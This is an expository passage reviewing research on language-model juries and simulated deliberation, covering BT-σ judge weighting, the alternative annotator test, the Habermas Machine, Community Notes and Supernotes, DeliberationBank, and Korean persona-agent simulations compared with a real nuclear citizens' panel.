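### Judges of unequal reliability

The median gives every judge an equal say, although some judges are much better than others. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability without any human ratings. Their method, BT-σ, has the judges compare texts in pairs. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, which gives each text i a quality s_i. BT-σ adds a number σ_k for each judge k:

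probability that judge k prefers i to j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k))

If text i is one unit better than text j, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers it with a probability of 88%. For a judge with σ_k = 2, the probability is only 62%. The method works as follows:

1. Each judge compares every pair of texts in both orders and gives a probability that one is better.
2. Averaging the two orders removes any preference for whichever text came first.
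3. A computer searches for the qualities and the values of σ_k that together best fit all the judges' probabilities.

The search can identify an unreliable judge because that judge's answers contradict each other. No set of qualities can explain the answers of a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The best fit for such a judge is a large σ_k, which brings the predicted probabilities close to 50% and reduces the judge's influence on the ranking.

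Qian and colleagues tested eight small models as judges of summaries of 100 news articles. Averaging the judges' probabilities gave a rank correlation of 0.452 with human ratings. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised this to 0.494, and BT-σ raised it to 0.505. But the best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504 with the ordinary model. The jury's advantage was that nobody had to know beforehand which judge was best, but it took much more work because each judge made 240 comparisons per article for each quality.

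BT-σ measures consistency, which is only partly related to accuracy. Its estimates of judges' reliability had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely the judges contradicted themselves, but only 0.72 with how well they matched people. If most judges consistently prefer longer answers, BT-σ will treat length as a sign of quality. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the method needs a model's internal probabilities, which closed models don't provide. All the models in the hospital jury were closed.

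Organisers who have some human verdicts can learn the weights from those instead. Norris and Yanishevsky, of the translation company Smartling, did this for a jury that decides whether a machine translation is fit to publish unedited. A majority vote would have counted GPT-5.4 like any other judge, but one version of the jury gave it a negative weight on computing texts because its verdicts tended to be the opposite of the linguists'.

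However, learned weights didn't guarantee a better result. The study compares a three-model jury with its best member nine times, including comparisons that use the reading of the labels that suited single models better. The jury did better in four, equally well in two and worse in three.

### Deciding whether a model may replace a person

None of these methods sets a standard for when a jury is good enough to use. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose one that gives a yes-or-no answer:

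1. At least three people rate the same random sample of texts, usually 50 to 100.
2. The organisers set one person aside. For each text, they check whether the model or that person came closer to the ratings of the others. A tie counts for both.
3. They calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model.
4. They subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
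5. The model beats that person if its figure is still higher by a statistically significant margin.
6. The organisers repeat this for each person and correct for having run several tests. The model may replace people if it beats at least half of them.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the model beats a doctor. Suppose the model does at least as well as a doctor on 80 of 100 texts, and the doctor does at least as well as the model on 85. The model beats the doctor with the experts' allowance of 0.2 (p = 0.007), even though the doctor did slightly better, but not with the crowd workers' allowance of 0.1 (p = 0.2). The test is therefore easiest for the model to pass where human skill costs the most, which is often where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues suggest that organisers in high-stakes fields require the model to beat more than half of the people.

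The test assumes that the human raters are suited to the task and that their combined ratings are close to the truth. By design, a model that always gave the majority's answer would get a perfect result, while one that noticed an error everyone else had missed would score lower. Models also rarely pass when the raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the model or a human rater is closer to the group. Calderon and colleagues see this as useful, since it can reveal unclear instructions or unqualified raters.

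At least one of the 2024 models tested passed on nine of the ten sets of texts and images. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed on features of colour but struggled with features of shape, such as asymmetry. Several models combined did no better than one model given four worked examples.

No one has run this test on the hospital jury. It requires separate scores from at least three people, and only 30 diagnoses have scores from even two panels. Three specialists could provide enough data by each scoring 100 diagnoses, for a total of 300 scores, fewer than the 330 that the first panels gave.

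### Cases on which people disagree

The hospital study and the alternative annotator test both report how well models match people overall, but a single figure can hide large differences between easy and contested cases. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) measured these differences with everyday dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote alternative next lines, and five people rated each one on qualities such as how closely its content matched the original line. The raters' average agreement beyond chance was only 0.33, about the same as between the two NeurIPS committees. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items.

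The researchers then checked how often a model judge gave the same rating as the largest group of people.

| Agreement among the five people | People who gave the winning rating | Model judge, five-point scale | Model judge, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five | 47% | 34% | 75.5% |
| Three or four | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Five yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so the 75.5% presumably comes from items with missing votes or from a grouping based on another rating. On both scales, model judges matched people best where people agreed with each other.

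Some of this is unavoidable, because when two people rate an item 3 and the others rate it 1, 2 and 5, the winning rating is partly an accident and no judge could match it reliably. The people gave the winning rating only 47% of the time. The model's 34% is therefore weak evidence that it judged these items badly, though a high score on easy items is no better evidence that it can judge hard ones.

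Suppose 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are contested, and a jury matches the doctors on 93% of the easy cases and 75% of the contested ones. Its overall agreement is 89%, but it disagrees with the doctors on a quarter of the contested cases, which are the ones for which a hospital would convene a panel. On the easy cases, a single doctor would usually have given the same answer as the panel.

The hospital study shows a similar pattern across its four scores. The re-scoring panels and each model on the jury agreed with the first panels most about the diagnosis and least about the differential diagnosis.

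A hospital that looks for contested cases by checking where the jury disagrees could miss some, because the three models often made the same severe errors. Rouillard and colleagues tried another approach, which did not require a panel's answer key. Several models diagnosed each patient, and the jury scored those diagnoses against the ward doctors' own. The researchers chose 54% of the 300 cases for review because every model's diagnosis had scored badly, a sign that the models and the ward doctors disagreed.

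The panels rejected the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases and did so more often when the jury's safety score was lower. Used for triage, the jury directs the doctors' time to disputed cases and leaves the decisions to them. It misses mistakes that the models and the ward doctors both make.

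## Drafts chosen by predicted votes and then put to real people

The models on the hospital jury scored diagnoses without standing in for any particular doctor. A predicted jury forecasts the votes of particular people, which suits texts that have to satisfy a group, such as a joint statement or a public correction. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. A model writes many drafts.
2. A second model forecasts how each person would rate or rank every draft.
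3. A voting rule combines the forecasts and picks a draft.
4. Real people read the chosen draft and accept or reject it.

Few people would read 100 versions of the same paragraph, but a model can predict how they would vote on each one. Showing the winning draft to real people then tests whether they like it, though it can't show whether they would have preferred a draft they never saw.

An early form is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022 for classifying texts on which people disagree, such as online comments that only some readers find toxic. A model learns to predict how each person who labelled its training data would judge a text. The operator chooses which kinds of people sit on the jury and in what proportions, and the system combines their predicted verdicts. A website could, for example, give more seats to groups that online abuse often targets. The operator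 has to state openly whose judgement counts, but the jurors never see the new comments.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" writes statements on political questions for small groups to endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in *Science* with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups usually had five members, and a round went as follows:

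1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes candidate statements.
3. A second model forecasts how each member would rank the candidates, and a voting rule combines the forecasts to decide which statements the group sees.
4. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
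5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, which the members also rank.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised winner.

Each round took about 15 minutes. The members never talked to one another, so any exchange of reasons went through the model.

An invented example with three people and three drafts shows how the forecasts produce a choice.

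| Forecast for | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Vote at 16 in all elections | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Keep the age at 18 |
| Ben | Keep the age at 18 | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Vote at 16 in all elections |
| Chloe | Vote at 16 in local elections only | Vote at 16 in all elections | Keep the age at 18 |

Each draft is one person's first choice, so counting first choices gives a three-way tie. In two-way comparisons, the local-elections draft beats each of the others by two votes to one. Ben and Chloe prefer it to voting at 16 in all elections, and Ana and Chloe prefer it to keeping the age at 18.

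Suppose the forecast for Chloe is wrong, and her real ranking is the same as Ana's. The all-elections draft would then beat each of the others by two votes to one. If the group saw only the local-elections draft, its members might accept it without knowing that most of them would have preferred another. The Habermas Machine reduces this risk by showing people several statements and asking for critiques.

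The voting rule must also handle near-identical drafts. Suppose two people favour the local-elections draft and one wants to keep the age at 18. If the model adds a reworded copy of the first draft and one of its two supporters prefers the copy, each of the three drafts gets one first choice. If drafts are compared two at a time, both versions still beat the draft that keeps the age at 18 by two to one. Tessler and colleagues chose a rule under which adding a near-copy of one draft doesn't change whether a different draft wins, a property voting theorists call independence of clones.

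### Comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

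This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it provides little evidence of how the machine compares with professional mediators. The human mediators' process also had no critique stage. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and people tended to rate longer statements more highly. But people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

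A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The summary printed with the paper nevertheless reports higher ratings for "perceived fairness". This may refer to the raters' judgement that the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

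The critiques helped. In three sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked a statement more just because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. They still preferred the statements that took their critiques into account.

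Groups also became less divided. In one set, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, members rated each other's opinions instead of a mediator's statements, and their agreement did not change. Opinions seemed to converge in much the same way in rounds that the human mediators won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the model.

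### Minority views and other objections

A statement that most members like could still leave out the minority's views. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues converted the opinions and statements into numbers that represented their positions on each question. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the critiques gave the minority slightly more than proportional influence on the text.

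Members' own opinions tended to move the other way. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Both results can be true, since a statement that takes the minority's objections seriously may also persuade some of the minority to change sides. The weights are only a rough guide because the numerical positions of people's opinions correlated at just 0.64 with the positions they reported.

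A more basic objection is that the machine doesn't check facts. If all five members believe the same false claim about immigration, the machine can write a false statement that they all endorse. Tessler and colleagues accept this, and reply that other democratic processes have the same weakness and that organisers should add safeguards such as expert testimony. Their virtual citizens' assembly, with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a normal assembly, so it didn't test that remedy.

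The machine might also influence people's opinions. During the assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and the direction in which its members' opinions changed (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but repeating the same questions with a machine built on a different model would be a stronger test.

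Others may doubt that agreement is worth seeking, since a vague statement can hide a conflict. Tessler and colleagues answer that a statement can describe several opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair record without sharing every view in it. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes a high endorsement rating harder to interpret.

In the private format, people miss the chance to get to know one another, but nobody can dominate the conversation or simply copy an opinion leader.

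### How Community Notes counts support

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, because under a majority vote the political side with more raters could get its notes displayed whatever others thought.

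In simplified form, its algorithm treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + note's helpfulness score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The baseline accounts for how generous raters usually are. The algorithm estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, and these estimates closely match political leanings, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The last term accounts for support that a note gets only because it suits one side. The remainder is the helpfulness score, for which *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of 0.4.

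For example, suppose the baseline is 0.3, left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1, and right-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. Two notes are each rated by ten people, eight of whom find the note helpful.

| | Left-wing raters who found it helpful | Right-wing raters who found it helpful | Slant | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0.5 |
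| Second note | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

X would display the first note but not the second. For the second, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for left-wing raters and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for right-wing ones, so the slant explains the whole difference between the two groups. The real algorithm also lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

### Supernotes

This rule is demanding. On 91% of the posts for which volunteers had proposed a note, no note ever won enough support for X to display it. De and colleagues suspected that some useful notes failed because they were one-sided or contained only part of the context. They used a predicted jury to combine them:

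1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 drafts for each post, based on the notes that volunteers had already proposed.
2. Filters removed drafts that were biased, speculative or too long, or that contained broken or new links.
3. A model trained on past Community Notes ratings forecast how randomly chosen raters would rate each draft.
4. The Community Notes algorithm combined the forecasts, and the draft with the highest score became the "Supernote".

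The forecasting model gives the probability of each rating, and the researchers drew each vote at random using these probabilities. If the model gives each of 100 raters a 60% chance of answering "helpful" and a 40% chance of "not helpful", this method would produce about 60 helpful votes. Recording each rater's more likely answer would produce 100.

In a test on notes that people had already rated, the predicted jury picked the most helpful note on a post 70% of the time, nearly twice as often as guessing would. It was right 76% of the time with two notes to choose from but only 49% with more than three, so choosing among 100 drafts is presumably harder still.

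The researchers then asked 42 Americans, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning, to compare Supernotes with the best existing notes. Each person judged 12 posts without knowing which note was which. They chose the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Participants earned $15 an hour and typically took 25.5 minutes, so their pay came to about $270 in total.

Both the model's writing and the predicted jury's choice of draft contributed to this success. In a follow-up, 20 people chose between the Supernote and a random draft by the same model. They picked the Supernote 61.5% of the time, so the jury's choice was somewhat better than a typical draft.

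The 75.2% applies only to posts that De and colleagues selected because the predicted jury's ratings put the Supernote ahead of the existing notes and above 0.4. When they ran the algorithm on the participants' real ratings, the Supernotes averaged 0.32, which was higher than the 0.24 average for the best existing notes but below the 0.4 threshold.

One likely reason for the gap is that picking the highest of many forecasts favours drafts that the model has overrated. Each note also had only about five raters, which may have lowered its score. If the researchers had relied only on the forecasts, they would have concluded that X could display every Supernote in the test.

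### AI writers on the live platform

X admitted the first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at X's owner, SpaceXAI, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer submits at least 50 trial notes. Software checks that the notes' links work and that the notes aren't abusive, and a model predicts whether raters would find that they address the post without adding opinion.

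After that, the number of notes a writer can submit depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. A writer with 14 helpful and four unhelpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day, while a writer at 20% can submit 500. X labels the notes as AI-generated, and volunteers still decide which ones appear.

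The company's own Community Writer works much like the Supernotes system. Two versions of Grok each write up to three drafts, and a forecasting model picks the better ones. Other models reject notes that raters seem unlikely to accept. Once raters can see a note, another model tracks their votes and can delete the note after as few as three.

In June 2026, this program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters accepted, while using 22% of the ratings. These figures imply that its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be accepted as everyone else's and needed about a quarter as many ratings per accepted note. Deleting weak notes early explains some of the lower use of ratings. Early deletion also keeps notes from reaching "not helpful" status, so Miller and colleagues sensibly count deleted notes as low quality.

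The share of notes written by AI grew quickly. Soon after AI writers were introduced, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of the notes visible each day. In May 2026, Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* argued that power over the program was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose bots' settings affected which languages and topics got notes. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI".

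Miller and colleagues add that the number of accepted notes per day rose by 86% in about a year. In June, 42% of posts with an accepted note had only AI-written proposals. They take this as a sign that volunteers saw no need to write an alternative, but some volunteers may have arrived too late or stopped writing. The ratings aren't evidence against Indicator's criticism, because people can vote only on proposed notes.

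The evidence on acceptance from outside studies is less clear. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. Raters accepted 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

The comparison was unfair to the AI writer. It received posts only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both human and AI notes, two-thirds of the human notes came before the AI ones. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. Raters of all political leanings tended to prefer the AI notes, though the preference was weaker among those on the right.

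De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found the opposite order across the whole platform. Between February and May 2026, raters accepted 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The results probably differ because Li and Bakker counted human notes only on posts that many users had flagged, whereas people can write notes on any post, including those that few raters will see.

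The same study examined "collaborative notes", which X introduced in February 2026. Grok writes a draft, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it, much as the Habermas Machine revises a statement after critiques. The revisions made the notes more helpful on average, but raters accepted only 1.8% of the notes. A typical note had five raters, the minimum for calculating a score. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments were paid or recruited to stay for a whole session, but a platform can't expect volunteers to stay that long.

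### DeliberationBank

Large public consultations can't ask every participant to rank drafts, so an accurate forecast of their reactions would be especially useful. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DeliberationBank, to test how well models can summarise opinions and predict people's reactions to the summaries.

The researchers collected 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping and American tariffs. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. The researchers then recruited 4,500 other people, six for each summary. Each person wrote their own opinion and rated how well the summary represented it, how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared the summary with a second one.

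The models had not read these people's opinions, so a low score for representation could mean either that a model had left out a view or that nobody in its sample had expressed it.

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements and tested it on the other 900. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. DeliberationJudge took 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the general-purpose models took more than eight.

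The trained judge had an advantage because it had learned from ratings of summaries by the same five models on the same ten questions. Even so, with a correlation of 0.48, it predicted many individual reactions wrongly. Its ranking of the five models correlated with people's ranking at 0.70 overall and 0.60 on representation. With only five models, a random order would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six.

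DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 mini on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of model made little difference. Summaries improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers had converted the ratings from a scale of 1 to 5, on which 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point.

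They also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, while randomly selected opinions scored 0.001 lower. The unusual opinions overlapped little with those of people who felt they were in a minority, which is possible because people can misjudge how common their views are.

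All these gaps are in DeliberationJudge's scores, not in ratings by the people whose opinions it scored. A model trained mostly on common opinions might underestimate how well a summary covers an unusual one, and the comparison with random opinions can't rule this out. The under-representation of minority views is therefore plausible but not firmly established. Asking people in the minority to rate the summaries themselves would settle the question.

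The Habermas Machine gave minorities more than their share of influence, but a minority in those groups was usually one or two people out of five, and each could write a critique before the final version. In DeliberationBank, a person with a rare opinion was one of up to 1,000 and had no chance to object. A consultation could add a critique stage by sending the draft summary back to a sample of participants, including some with unusual opinions, and asking them what was missing.

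### Acceptance is not accuracy

Whether people accept a text doesn't establish whether it is true, and no experts checked the chosen texts for accuracy in any of these studies. The table shows each study's criterion for success and the closest the study came to testing accuracy.

| Study | What counted as success | Closest thing to an accuracy check |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | Group members preferred and endorsed the statement | Outside raters judged whether it was illogical |
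| Supernotes (De and colleagues) | People found the note more helpful | Software tested the links, and people rated the sources |
| X's Community Writer (Miller and colleagues) | Raters with different viewpoints accepted the note | Models screened the sources before submission |
| Independent AI writer (Li and Bakker) | Raters with different viewpoints found the note helpful | Raters could mark a note as incorrect |
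| DeliberationBank (Zhu and colleagues) | People felt that the summary represented them | People compared the summary with their own opinion |

Four of the five studies also share a co-author, Michiel Bakker, so replications by unconnected teams would be useful.

Accuracy matters more for a correction that X attaches to someone's post than for a statement of what a group wants. Support from both political sides is some evidence that a correction is true, because people whose side it makes look bad have a reason to search for mistakes. But this support doesn't protect against mistakes that both sides believe or that nobody would notice without opening the source.

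Li and Bakker's results show that acceptance does not always track accuracy. Among people who criticized a note, 24.0% marked the AI notes as incorrect and 22.6% the human ones, which is not a significant difference. The AI notes did better on sources and neutral language. Their clearest weakness was that critics called 37% of them unnecessary, compared with 26% of the human notes, often because the AI writer had taken a joke literally.

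Direct evidence on accuracy is mixed. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), however, an automated check of health notes disagreed with raters' "helpful" verdicts by 11.7% on relevance and 14.0% on correctness. Some of these notes cited evidence that had little to do with their claims. The automated check can also be wrong, but raters can easily miss irrelevant evidence if they don't follow the links.

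Some tests of accuracy measure similarity to an accepted text. In Singh, Jaidka and Kan's *GitSearch* (2026), a model judge scores the facts in an AI-written note by comparing them with a human note that raters found helpful. Any mistake in the human note therefore counts as correct, as with the hospital panels' answer key.

Notes are also hard to compare with a chatbot's verdicts because the two may address different points. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check. Of the notes displayed on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% dealt with framing, context, outdated information or minor details without disputing the main claim, so the main claim and the note could both be right. Where a note did dispute the main claim, either Grok or the raters had made a mistake, and someone would have to check the evidence to find out which.

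## Rerunning real group discussions with language models

A predicted jury only forecasts votes on a finished text, while a simulated deliberation also includes the discussion in which people might change their minds. If the simulation were accurate, an organisation could learn what a panel would conclude without assembling one.

### A plan for simulated citizens' panels

Leike (2023), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, set out a plan for this in *A proposal for importing society's values*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He focused on questions that divide well-informed people because their values differ, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. Technology companies mostly settle such questions themselves.

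The alternative he had in mind was the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. But a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and training a chatbot can involve millions of these questions. His plan was to record some real deliberations and simulate the rest:

1. Collect questions that turn on values, such as how a chatbot should reply to a particular contentious request.
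2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them, with AI help on matters of fact, and record everything. Each person also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. Train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. Give copies of the model different backgrounds, have them discuss a new question, and combine their conclusions by a voting rule or a negotiated compromise.

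Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to object. This would start a simulated mini-public, and the user could read the discussion or join in. If the panel disagreed with the answer, the case could go to a human reviewer.

He did not want to replace real panels, and wrote that people should always take part in important decisions. He also listed weaknesses in his plan. Nobody would be accountable for a bad decision, most people would not understand the technology, and the models of 2023 were poor at simulating how people change their minds. He thought the best test was whether simulated panels reached the same decisions as real ones. It was also the most expensive test, because it required running real panels.

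Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, raise an objection that applies even if a simulation passes this test. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, and that automating those parts destroys the value. For example, perfectly predicting how someone would vote does not give that person a vote. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but see a use for them in the public discussion around those decisions.

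Leike and his critics agree about major decisions, so they mainly disagree about the millions of small ones. No citizen could vote on all of those, which favours Leike. But a company that trains a chatbot on a million simulated verdicts has in effect made a policy for all its users, even if each verdict was trivial.

Some scholars of deliberative democracy would use simulations only to help people discuss a question, and would leave the decision to them. For example, a real panel could start from a list of options and objections produced by a simulation, or a trainee facilitator could practise with simulated participants.

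### Persona agents and national surveys

A simulated panel can stand in for the public only if its members start with roughly the public's opinions. Jang, Min and colleagues at KAIST and Seoul National University tested this in South Korea in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), using 640 persona agents, each with an age, sex, education, region and short life story. The agents chose between two positions on eight policy questions, and the researchers compared their choices with two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The table gives five of the questions, with results for GPT-6-sol, the study's main model.

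| Share choosing the first option | People | Persona agents |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment first, or put economic growth first | 68% | 90% |
| Adapt to climate change first, or expand renewable energy first | 70% | 97% |
| Promote flexible work for parents, or raise the cap on parental-leave benefit | 61% | 100% |
| Support families with tax benefits, or with cash | 56% | 11% |
| Use stronger penalties against pollution, or rely first on voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |

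Across all eight questions, GPT-6-sol's agents were off from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points, and the averages for the six models tested ranged from 23 to 31. Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by only about nine points.

The agents also failed to reproduce differences between groups. The surveys allowed 110 comparisons, such as whether men or women favoured a policy more. GPT-6-sol's agents matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, with ten ties. For instance, people aged 60 and over supported penalties slightly more than people under 30 did, but the oldest agents supported them the least of any age group.

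Adding the life stories did not help. The average gap was 41 points when the model had no persona, 30 with only the four demographic facts, and 31 with the full story.

The gap between people and agents does not appear to come from the question format. The original surveys asked people to rank their choices from longer lists, and the researchers converted the rankings into two-way splits. When Jang and colleagues gave the agents the original lists, the gap on the seven comparable questions was 31 points, compared with 29 in the simpler format. The agents would also have little to disagree about on a panel, because those of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for pairs of people.

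### The sealed monologue

Jang and colleagues then had the agents discuss the questions. The transcripts looked like good discussions. Agents gave reasons, treated one another with respect and often changed sides, and by the third round about 94% of their turns responded to a specific earlier point, according to two other language models that rated them.

An agent can change sides for reasons unrelated to what the others said. To find out how much the exchange mattered, the researchers ran a control called a sealed monologue:

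1. Six agents answer the question privately. The researchers choose them so that three start on each side.
2. In the ordinary discussion, each agent speaks once per round for three rounds and sees everything said so far.
3. In the sealed monologue, the same agents receive the same instruction to continue the discussion, but each sees only its own earlier turns.
4. After every round, each agent answers the original question again in private.
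5. The researchers compare how many agents are on each side at the end of the two versions.

If the agents were persuading one another, discussions should end differently from sealed monologues. On housing support, an average of 5.70 of GPT-6-sol's six agents finished on the first side after a discussion, compared with 5.55 after sealed monologues. On the environment and growth, the average was 5.70 in both. In five of the six models, the average difference across all the questions was less than half an agent per room, which is too small to matter.

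When agents answered the survey repeatedly without speaking, the rooms stayed close to an even split, so repeating the survey did not by itself cause the shift. Each agent seems to have persuaded itself by speaking, usually to take the side that most personas of that model had initially chosen.

The others' contributions had some effect. Individual rooms differed more between discussion and monologue than between two runs of the same monologue. For GPT-6-sol, the extra difference was about a third of an agent, and most of it came from the question about penalties, the only one on which its personas had been fairly evenly divided. Averaging over rooms hides the effect when discussion pushes some rooms one way and some the other.

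The prompt had a much larger effect on whether agents changed sides than the other agents did. With no reminder of their starting position, 40% to 50% of agents switched. When the first prompt stated which side the agent supported, the figure fell to between 0% and 27%, depending on the model. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore determine, perhaps without realising it, how readily the simulated public changes its mind.

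A reader could not have detected any of this from the transcripts. Discussions in which no agents changed sides scored at least as well for reasoning, respect and responsiveness as those in which half did.

### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

Leike's preferred test requires a real panel, and South Korea held a suitable one in 2017. The government's committee on the Shin-Kori 5 and 6 nuclear reactors asked a citizens' panel whether construction should resume or stop. Organisers surveyed the members before they received any information, again after presentations and study materials, and again after a three-day session.

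Jang and colleagues used released records from the first survey to build 498 agents, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then held three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

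| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% | 46% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% | 46% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 61% | 43% | 49% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction. All six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it, and the closest was ten points away from the panel's result. Using the first survey as a forecast would have missed the final result by only about two points, and the researchers needed that survey to build the agents.

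Many people on the panel made up their minds during the real deliberation, even though the percentages stayed stable. Nearly 36% were undecided at the start and only about 3% at the end, and the newly decided split in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided. When agents could also reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% did so at first, depending on the model.

This was a demanding test because the simulation was much simpler than the real deliberation. Each agent was based on only five facts about a person and read two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, whereas the real participants spent three days with experts, moderators and other citizens. Those limits may explain why the agents' opinions changed differently from the participants', but five of the six models already got opinions significantly wrong before the agents had read or discussed anything.

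The agents did better at showing which groups were more favourable. Where real groups, such as supporters of different parties, differed by more than five points, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Such a simulation might therefore help a researcher predict which groups are more likely to object, but not how many people will.

All six models correctly stated the real outcome when asked directly, which should have made the task easier. Jang and colleagues repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant in case this information had distorted the answers. The change brought no model's final result more than two points closer to the panel's.

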